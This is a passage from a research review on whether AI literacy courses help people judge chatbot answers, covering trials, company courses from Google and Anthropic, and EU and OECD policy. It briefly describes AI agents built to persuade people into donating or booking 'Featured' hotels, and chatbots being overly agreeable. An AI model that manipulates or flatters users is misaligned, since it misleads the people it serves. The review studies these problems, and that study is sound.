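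The workshop mostly taught pupils to notice an inadequate answer and ask for a better one. This is useful for a science problem, but it won't help them spot a wrong date in an answer that looks complete. The workshop didn't teach them to check facts against outside sources, recognise sycophancy or decide when not to use AI.

### Playing the part of a language model

Another approach teaches people how a model learns by having them imitate it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, an online tutorial that takes people through three stages of training. Participants predict the next word, copy examples of good answers, and choose between responses to earn a reward. They also learn how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

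The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three AI agents built on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels while promoting those marked "Featured".

People who did the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the other group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, so the fall can't be attributed to the role play. Perhaps people became more wary because the video and the tutorial both discussed AI's limitations.

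The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, although the uncertainty range runs from 1% to 66%. The trial measured what people did, which makes it more informative than a questionnaire. But the share of people who were persuaded fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a genuine charity, so the tutorial may have made people less willing to act on anything an AI suggests rather than more discerning.

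The tutorial may have had a more selective effect on how much people gave. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18, against $60.82). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they are weak evidence. A stronger test would have included agents giving factual advice, some of it right and some wrong.

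### Trained doctors and faulty advice

Longer training doesn't make people immune to an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically.

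Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in half of the cases. If those errors did not affect scores on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

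The trial shows that trained doctors can still follow bad advice, but it doesn't show that their training was useless. The researchers randomised only whether the advice contained errors, and there was no untrained group to show whether doctors without the course would have done worse. Part of the gap between the two groups' scores may also reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, since error-free advice may have raised the first group's scores above what those doctors could have achieved alone.

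*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all of them had AI training. To measure the value of a course, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it before the test and others afterwards.

### An information literacy lesson

*Information literacy*, by Olson, Corcoran and colleagues, comes closest to testing information literacy teaching. The study covered 230 students from 19 disciplines in an introductory computing course at a public university in the western United States in spring 2024. The students were told to watch a 45-minute video on writing prompts, verifying the output and citing AI. They then asked a chatbot about a career that interested them and explained how they had checked its answers.

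The researchers marked this work with a rubric based on the ACRL Framework:

| Level for verification | What the student did | Share of students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No submission | – | 12.0% |
| Below benchmark | Showed no critical analysis of the output | 21.8% |
| Benchmark | Used other sources but didn't say which | 38.7% |
| Milestone | Also described possible inaccuracies and differences between the sources and the output | 16.2% |
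| Capstone | Also showed a strong understanding of where inaccuracies occur | 11.3% |

Only 27.5% reached the top two levels for verification, while 83.8% reached them for prompting the chatbot to generate something related to their field. Olson and colleagues conclude that many students accepted the output as fact and that the frame "Authority Is Constructed and Contextual" needs more attention.

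The rubric may make the students look less careful than they were. About two-thirds reached at least the benchmark, meaning they had consulted another source. To score higher, they had to describe possible inaccuracies, and a student who checked a correct answer and found nothing wrong would have had less to describe. The rubric therefore rewards checking, and perhaps doubt, but it doesn't measure whether students accepted the right answers.

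The study also had no comparison group or earlier assignment to measure improvement against, so it can't show what effect the video had. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of information literacy teaching that measures which AI answers students accept. The evidence for such teaching still comes from trials on websites and news.

### What educators did after a course

Teachers who take AI courses may pass on what they learn, including any gaps. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 people working in higher education who took *AI for Learning*, an online course designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks. These educators built 214 chatbots for purposes such as tutoring and giving feedback. The researchers then used a language model to help analyse 17,407 messages that the educators, their colleagues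 and later users exchanged with the chatbots over a year and a half.

The course had taught participants to recognise AI's limits and evaluate its answers. Yet only 9.6% of the instructions they wrote for their chatbots acknowledged hallucination. They repeatedly tested and refined 14% of the chatbots, and their tests did not cover 74% of the adversarial ways later users tried to misuse them. Even so, 36 of the chatbots reached students or other users.

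These records show what people did, and they cover a much longer period than the other studies, but there was no untrained group. Educators who left hallucination out of a chatbot's instructions may still have known about it, and some may have warned their students in class. The messages also don't show whether anyone believed a wrong answer.

### Four kinds of result

Sorting the results by what the researchers measured shows how little of the evidence concerns discernment:

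| Outcome | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Self-ratings were higher after Puppart and Aru's text and Fan and colleagues' tutorial |
| Attitude | Trust fell after both the tutorial and the comparison video; pupils' views changed little after Clerc and colleagues' workshop |
| Checking and questioning | Pupils asked more follow-up questions after the workshop; Olson and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues found much unchecked or lightly tested output, but had no comparison group |
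| Discernment | Lower after the text, though not formally tested; better on one measure after the workshop and not significantly different on another |

One of these courses shows some improvement in discernment, but none shows a clear improvement. Morrill and Noetel's earlier text counts as a second positive result if it did reduce both kinds of error. Mozannar and colleagues' onboarding and Koyuturk and colleagues' lesson on sycophancy had mixed results.

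Self-reports are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. Clerc and colleagues gave pupils one questionnaire about their views of AI and another about how they monitor their own thinking. Neither predicted how the pupils behaved with the chatbot, and the correlations with their final scores were 0.01 and 0.04. The AI questionnaire had not been validated for this age group, so a better one might predict more. But students in Brodsky and colleagues' trial of lateral reading also misreported their own habits.

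Many studies still depend on self-reports. In Fan and Liu (2026), *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, 313 university students in China looked back on how their AI skills had developed. The students reported that it was harder to improve at evaluating AI's output than at other skills, so courses may need to give evaluation more time. However, Fan and Liu didn't give the students a course or test their skills.

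*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston University course in which an instructor gave one section nine short demonstrations of how to use and evaluate AI. The study measured students' verification of AI output only by self-report. The instructor also led the study, and students weren't randomly assigned to the section, so the researchers treat their results as descriptive.

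Even good training might not reduce how much people use AI. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 American undergraduates. AI literacy was related to how students relied on AI, such as whether they kept control of their ideas and questioned the output, while their beliefs about AI's value were related to how much they relied on it. If this is right, a course that leaves students using AI just as often may still have worked. The data are again self-reported, and they can't show that literacy changed how students relied on AI.

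### Can AI knowledge make people overconfident?

People who know more about AI may also overestimate how well they use it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. On average they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People in an earlier study who worked without AI had averaged 9.5, so the AI probably helped, but participants still did slightly worse than GPT-4o did alone.

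Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21. They didn't solve more problems, and their confidence in an answer was no better a guide to whether it was correct. A second experiment, in which 452 people were paid for judging their performance accurately, found the same overall pattern.

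The link is small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. It may also reflect personality more than knowledge, since people who overrate their understanding of AI may overrate their test scores too. None of the participants took a course, so the experiments don't show that training causes overconfidence.

Fernandes and colleagues' questionnaire also covered practical use and critical appraisal of AI, and neither was significantly related to overestimation. Courses that focus on evaluating answers may therefore carry less risk than those that mainly explain the technology. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, similarly says in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be very technical and isn't really helping people interact fruitfully with AI.

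Real skill and overconfidence can also go together. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, people who reported higher AI literacy were better at judging the videos but overrated themselves by more. They may have learned something useful but overestimated how much they had learned.

Overconfidence doesn't always lead to overreliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI. The effect depends on what a person is overconfident about. A student who overrates her own maths may reject a correct solution, while one who overrates what she and the chatbot achieve together sees no reason to check the result. A course could cause either problem, and a test that counts only the wrong answers people accept would miss the correct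 ones they reject.

### Retention and transfer

None of the controlled trials shows whether the effects last. Puppart and Aru's students and Fan and colleagues' participants took their tests in the same session as the training, and Clerc and colleagues' pupils took theirs two days later. In the German trial of lateral reading, the trained groups' advantage had disappeared after two weeks, so a similar loss after AI literacy training wouldn't be surprising. Clerc and colleagues call for studies of retention, repeated practice, new tasks and work without a chatbot.

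There is a little evidence of transfer between tasks. The French workshop used exercises from other subjects, so pupils had to apply the training to science problems they hadn't practised. But those problems still came with a prompt to accept or replace. Outside a study, pupils aren't given defective prompts to replace, and Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that writing a prompt from scratch is a different task.

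Skills learned on one AI system may also not transfer to newer ones. In the Estonian experiment, one of GPT-4o's wrong solutions depended on an object that weighed −200 grams. Students can learn to spot absurdities like this, but that won't help much if the next model's mistakes are plausible. Testing students on a different model from the one they practised with would show whether they had learned to judge AI or only to recognise one chatbot's typical mistakes.

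Xiao and colleagues' records suggest that people keep using what a course lets them copy. The course taught educators several parts of a good prompt and gave them a template with a place for each. About 90% of the instructions they wrote for their chatbots included a role and a context. Strategies that the course taught but left out of the template were much rarer, with 31% of the instructions including worked examples and 2% telling the chatbot to reason in steps. A role and a context are also easier to write, so the template may not explain the whole difference. Still, a teacher who wants students to keep checking AI answers could give them a short written routine to use with every assignment, instead of relying on them to remember one lesson.

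## What do AI companies and governments teach users about trust?

Most people who are taught to judge AI answers will probably learn from the company that built the chatbot, an employer or a school, rather than in a trial of AI literacy training. Companies and governments now offer plenty of advice on checking answers, but none of those described here has published figures on which answers people accept after getting it.

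### Google and the public libraries

Google's course, Super Searchers, draws directly on information literacy. According to Check Please's *Google Super Searchers*, a page about Mike Caulfield's projects, development began in October 2021 and Google launched the course in August 2023 through the Public Library Association, a division of the American Library Association. The course follows Caulfield's SIFT moves and teaches people to use "About this result", a panel describing the website behind a search result. The Public Library Association's *Super Searchers & Meet LEO* offers library workers slides in seven languages and a short video on each move. The 2025 edition added information created with generative AI, and Google now describes the course as teaching information literacy with SIFT and AI Mode.

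One idea in the course suits calibrated trust well. *Are you a super searcher?*, an abstract published by the International Federation of Library Associations, warns against judging trustworthiness by asking "Is this AI-generated?" A reader who rejects everything an AI wrote will also reject its correct answers.

Google has had Super Searchers translated into a dozen languages, and more than 11,000 educators in India have taken the training. Caulfield calls it "one of the most successful information literacy initiatives in history". But these figures don't measure what people learned. Neither do the thousand-odd tests that Caulfield ran for the AI Mode update, which graded the AI's answers rather than readers' judgement.

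Students should know that Google made a course in which they check claims with a Google product, just as viewers of Caulfield's milk video should know if the dairy industry made it. Google's role is a reason to practise with other tools as well, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. A community college librarian who commented on Caulfield's proposal had tried an example in three chatbots. Gemini gave sources, while ChatGPT and Copilot answered without them. Her conclusion was to "check the LLM outside of the LLM".

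NNYLN's *What's going on with AI information literacy these days?*, a guide from a library network in New York State, notes that most major AI companies, including OpenAI, offer basic training or certification for their own products. Such a course could teach users about the particular mistakes a product makes, which a general course can't, but it could also mainly present the product's features.

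### Anthropic's courses and data

Anthropic bases its AI Fluency courses on a framework that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with the company. The framework lists 24 behaviours, from clarifying a goal to being honest about AI's part in the work. It groups some of these under "discernment", which Anthropic uses to mean judging an AI's output in general. Researchers who measure discernment in trials define it more strictly.

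For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), the company had its models look for 11 of these behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About one conversation in eight produced a finished item, such as a document or an app. In those conversations, users gave more instructions but did less checking:

| What users did | Difference when Claude produced a finished item |
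| --- | --- |
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no questioning, but also that people may check it outside the chat by testing an app or showing a draft to a colleague. It found a larger difference between people who kept refining an answer and those who accepted the first one, with the refiners 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. However, their conversations were probably longer, which would have given them more chances to question it.

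The bigger limitation is that the Index records whether users questioned Claude, not whether Claude was wrong. Someone with no discernment would look very fluent if they challenged every answer.

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, covers some of what the Index misses. Claude interviewed 129 people who had registered for an AI Fluency course. About half (51%) described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. This is close to lateral reading, although neither report mentions information literacy. Ten accounts involved a second AI, which is a weaker check if both AIs make the same errors.

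Lack of expertise was the most common obstacle to checking among the 62 people who named one, though Anthropic had expected the main obstacle to be time pressure. One learner watched gardening videos so they could judge Claude's gardening advice. This problem may be growing. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) cites a Microsoft survey of more than 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, 58% of whom now produce work they couldn't produce without it. These people often don't know enough to judge the result, and a general course on AI can't teach them the subject.

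Some of the interviewees' habits look better than Anthropic's advice. The company recommends a prompt that asks Claude to answer first, then quote a source for each claim and label the rest "unsourced". The label shows users what to check first. But asking for sources afterwards encourages Claude to find support for an answer it has already written, which is how unfaithful citations arise. Some interviewees who had been misled by an error now make Claude quote its source before it recommends anything. The quotation then becomes part of the text Claude works from, although the recommendation may still not follow from it.

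Neither report shows whether the courses work. The interviewees were volunteers, mostly daily users, and Anthropic didn't compare them with untrained people or with themselves before the course. It plans studies to measure the effect of one of its tools.

### Notices and prompts inside the product

Many users take no course and see only the product's own guidance, often a one-line warning that it can make mistakes. On its help page for AI Mode, Google warns that the tool "doesn't always get it right" but also assures readers that high-quality web content supports its answers. Both statements apply to every answer, so neither helps a user decide which answers to check.

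A fixed notice might still make people more cautious in general, but the evidence isn't encouraging. Peters and Scharlau's general warnings didn't help. Chiang and Yin's warning worked better, but it named a specific weakness. Neither team tested the notice that appears under a commercial chatbot's answers. People see that notice hundreds of times and may start to ignore it.

Google's AI Mode has a more informative feature. It sometimes shows a set of web links instead of an answer when the system isn't confident enough in the answer's quality or helpfulness. This works like "I don't know", and it varies with the question, as a useful signal must. But users may not realise why they were shown links, and when they do get an answer, they would still need to know how often such answers are wrong.

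Anthropic's version is a "discernment nudge", an add-on that detects complex tasks and has Claude suggest further checks before the user leaves the chat. It is better targeted than a fixed notice if complex tasks are the ones Claude gets wrong. Anthropic tried it with a few businesses and reports only "directional evidence" that such pauses help, without figures. Users also have to install it, and those who do are probably already among the more careful.

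### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The European Union is the only jurisdiction with a general legal duty to promote AI literacy at work, according to Velasco and colleagues. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025 to organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally. The original text didn't say how much literacy was "sufficient", and law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) calls the article a central point of contention in the negotiations over amending the Act. The amending regulation dates from 8 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows what changed:

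| | Original Article 4 | As amended in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What organisations must do | Ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they can | "Support the development of AI literacy" |
| What each person must reach | A sufficient level, undefined | Organisations need not guarantee any specific level |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states support these efforts, and the Commission publishes practical examples |

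The new duty requires effort but does not require a particular result. 9am.works, a site for freelancers, quotes the official reason for the change, that the old duty created "an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises". The site also quotes Commission guidance that national authorities would enforce the article from 2 August 2026 and could impose penalties.

*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that to comply, organisations should consider the risks of the particular systems they use and keep up with changes, but don't need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator advises them to record what they taught, for how long and to whom, and to evaluate whether it met its goals. It warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. So employers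 have some reason to care about results, even though they could probably comply without testing whether staff can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Article 4 also leaves out most of the people who ask chatbots everyday questions. It covers an organisation's staff and others who work with AI on its behalf, and the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. An AI company therefore has to support its employees' AI literacy, but Article 4 doesn't require it to teach its customers anything.

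Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any corporate or public programme does what Article 4 calls for. They suggest several reasons. Corporate training aims at productivity, so it teaches people how to get good output from a system but not how to recognise when the system misleads them. Nobody sets a minimum standard for courses. Researchers developed the existing AI literacy tests for students and the general public, and have checked few of them beyond basic validity.

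Velasco and colleagues propose sorting workers into three tiers by how they use AI instead of by job title. Everyone would learn that AI can make things up, people who use AI in their jobs would learn how their particular systems fail, and people who oversee high-risk systems would learn when to override them. The middle tier fits calibrated trust well because it ties the lesson to a system and a task. But only the top tier requires an assessment of competence. For an accountant who uses a chatbot all day, the employer would need only training records and a written explanation of why the training suits the job. They also ask governments to commission a proper test, and they sensibly oppose certificates until one exists.

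### Schools and public training schemes

The best official wording on reliance comes from a framework for schools that sets out 19 competences. The European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, announced it on 18 June 2026 (*New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft.

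One competence in OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is to evaluate whether AI outputs "should be accepted, revised or rejected". This is closer to calibrated trust than ACRL's warnings for college students, because acceptance can be the right answer. The framework illustrates it at three levels:

- *Basic.* Pupils compare an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught.
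- *Intermediate.* They plan a visitor's trip to their home town and check an AI's restaurant recommendations for outdated or invented entries.
- *Advanced.* They check several AI interpretations of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

The restaurant exercise is particularly good because pupils know the town and can spot errors that an outsider would miss. But in all three exercises, pupils aren't asked to count how often the AI was right, or to compare its record on restaurants with its record on maths. A teacher could add both steps in ten minutes.

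The framework also includes a question for older pupils about whether companies design chatbots to be overly agreeable so that people use them more, though this sycophancy can be an unintended result of training too. Companies have less reason to include that question in their own courses.

Other advice may soon be outdated. One teacher-guided activity has pupils match tools to tasks, using AI for summarising and search engines for research. But many chatbots now search the web, and in NPR's audit of false news stories, chatbots failed less often than search engines. Pupils could learn more from another competence, deciding for each task whether to use AI at all.

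The European Commission links the framework to a Media and AI Literacy assessment in PISA 2029, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. That test could measure discernment in many countries at once if it mixes right and wrong AI outputs, but it will reward the most suspicious pupils if it only asks them to find mistakes.

American guidance is voluntary. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent an AI literacy framework to state workforce agencies, community colleges and other training bodies. According to THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026), the framework defines AI literacy as the ability to use and evaluate AI responsibly, and lists "hallucinations and accuracy limits" among the principles workers should understand. *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* (2026), from the employment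 law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that the framework contains no worker protections or new requirements.

Velasco and colleagues describe a British government programme with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030. Companies developed the short courses, the government assesses them against its own benchmark, and people who finish earn a government-backed digital badge. The badge shows that someone completed a course that met the benchmark, but not that they know when to rely on AI.

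### Who should carry the burden?

Critics of user training argue that it shifts work from a few companies that could fix a fault to millions of people who can't. For example, a link-testing tool almost eliminated dead links in Rao and colleagues' tests. Teaching people to test links themselves would take much more effort and produce a worse result. If 10 million British workers each spent one hour learning to check AI answers, the training would take more than 5,000 years of full-time work, not counting the time they then spent checking.

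They can also point to the companies' interests. The most valuable thing a course could teach may be when not to use the company's product, but that advice loses the company business. In another example, Anthropic responded to its finding about polished output by advising users to pause when work looks good, although the company has more control than they do over how finished a doubtful answer looks. The discernment nudge, however, is an attempt to change the product.

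Defenders of training reply that no design can remove the need for judgement. Models will still make some errors, and a chatbot often has no information about how an answer will be used. It may give the same drug dose to a student writing an essay and to a parent about to give a child medicine, and only the parent needs to check it with a pharmacist. Defenders add that companies are well placed to teach because they have test results and usage data that librarians lack. Their argument that companies may lose users they let down is weak, because users can't punish errors they never notice.

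The two sides disagree less once you separate the parts of the rule for when a check is worth the time. The company can measure the error rate, while the user usually knows better how much harm a mistake would do. The company can also make checks quicker, for instance by linking to the exact passage behind a claim, but the user has to carry them out. It is therefore reasonable to expect a parent to look up a dose, but not to work out from her own chats how often the system gets doses wrong.

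### What companies would have to disclose

Users, or the people who teach them, would need several facts about the version they are using:

- how often it is wrong, and how often it declines to answer, on common kinds of question such as drug doses, election rules and case law
- whether a given answer came from a search or from training alone
- how often answers are right at each level of any confidence signal, including the hidden threshold at which AI Mode shows links instead
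- which tasks an update made worse, as well as which it improved

A law student might then read, to use invented figures, that 12 in 100 case citations were wrong in October and 20 in 100 were wrong after November's update. She would learn far more from this than from a warning that the AI "can make mistakes".

Companies could choose easy questions to make their error rates look good, so someone independent should pick the questions and keep them secret. The tests should use the product that the public uses, not the developer interface. Most users would never read a table of error rates, but librarians and teachers could read it for them and build lessons around it, much as they already recommend different databases for medicine and law.

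Companies could also find out whether users already tell right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic has software that detects when people question Claude. If experts graded a sample of the answers in those conversations, the company could report whether users question wrong answers more often than right ones. The results would not include any checking that users do outside the chat. Reading conversations also raises privacy concerns, but a company could ask for volunteers, since people donated their chats to Amani and colleagues' study of citations.
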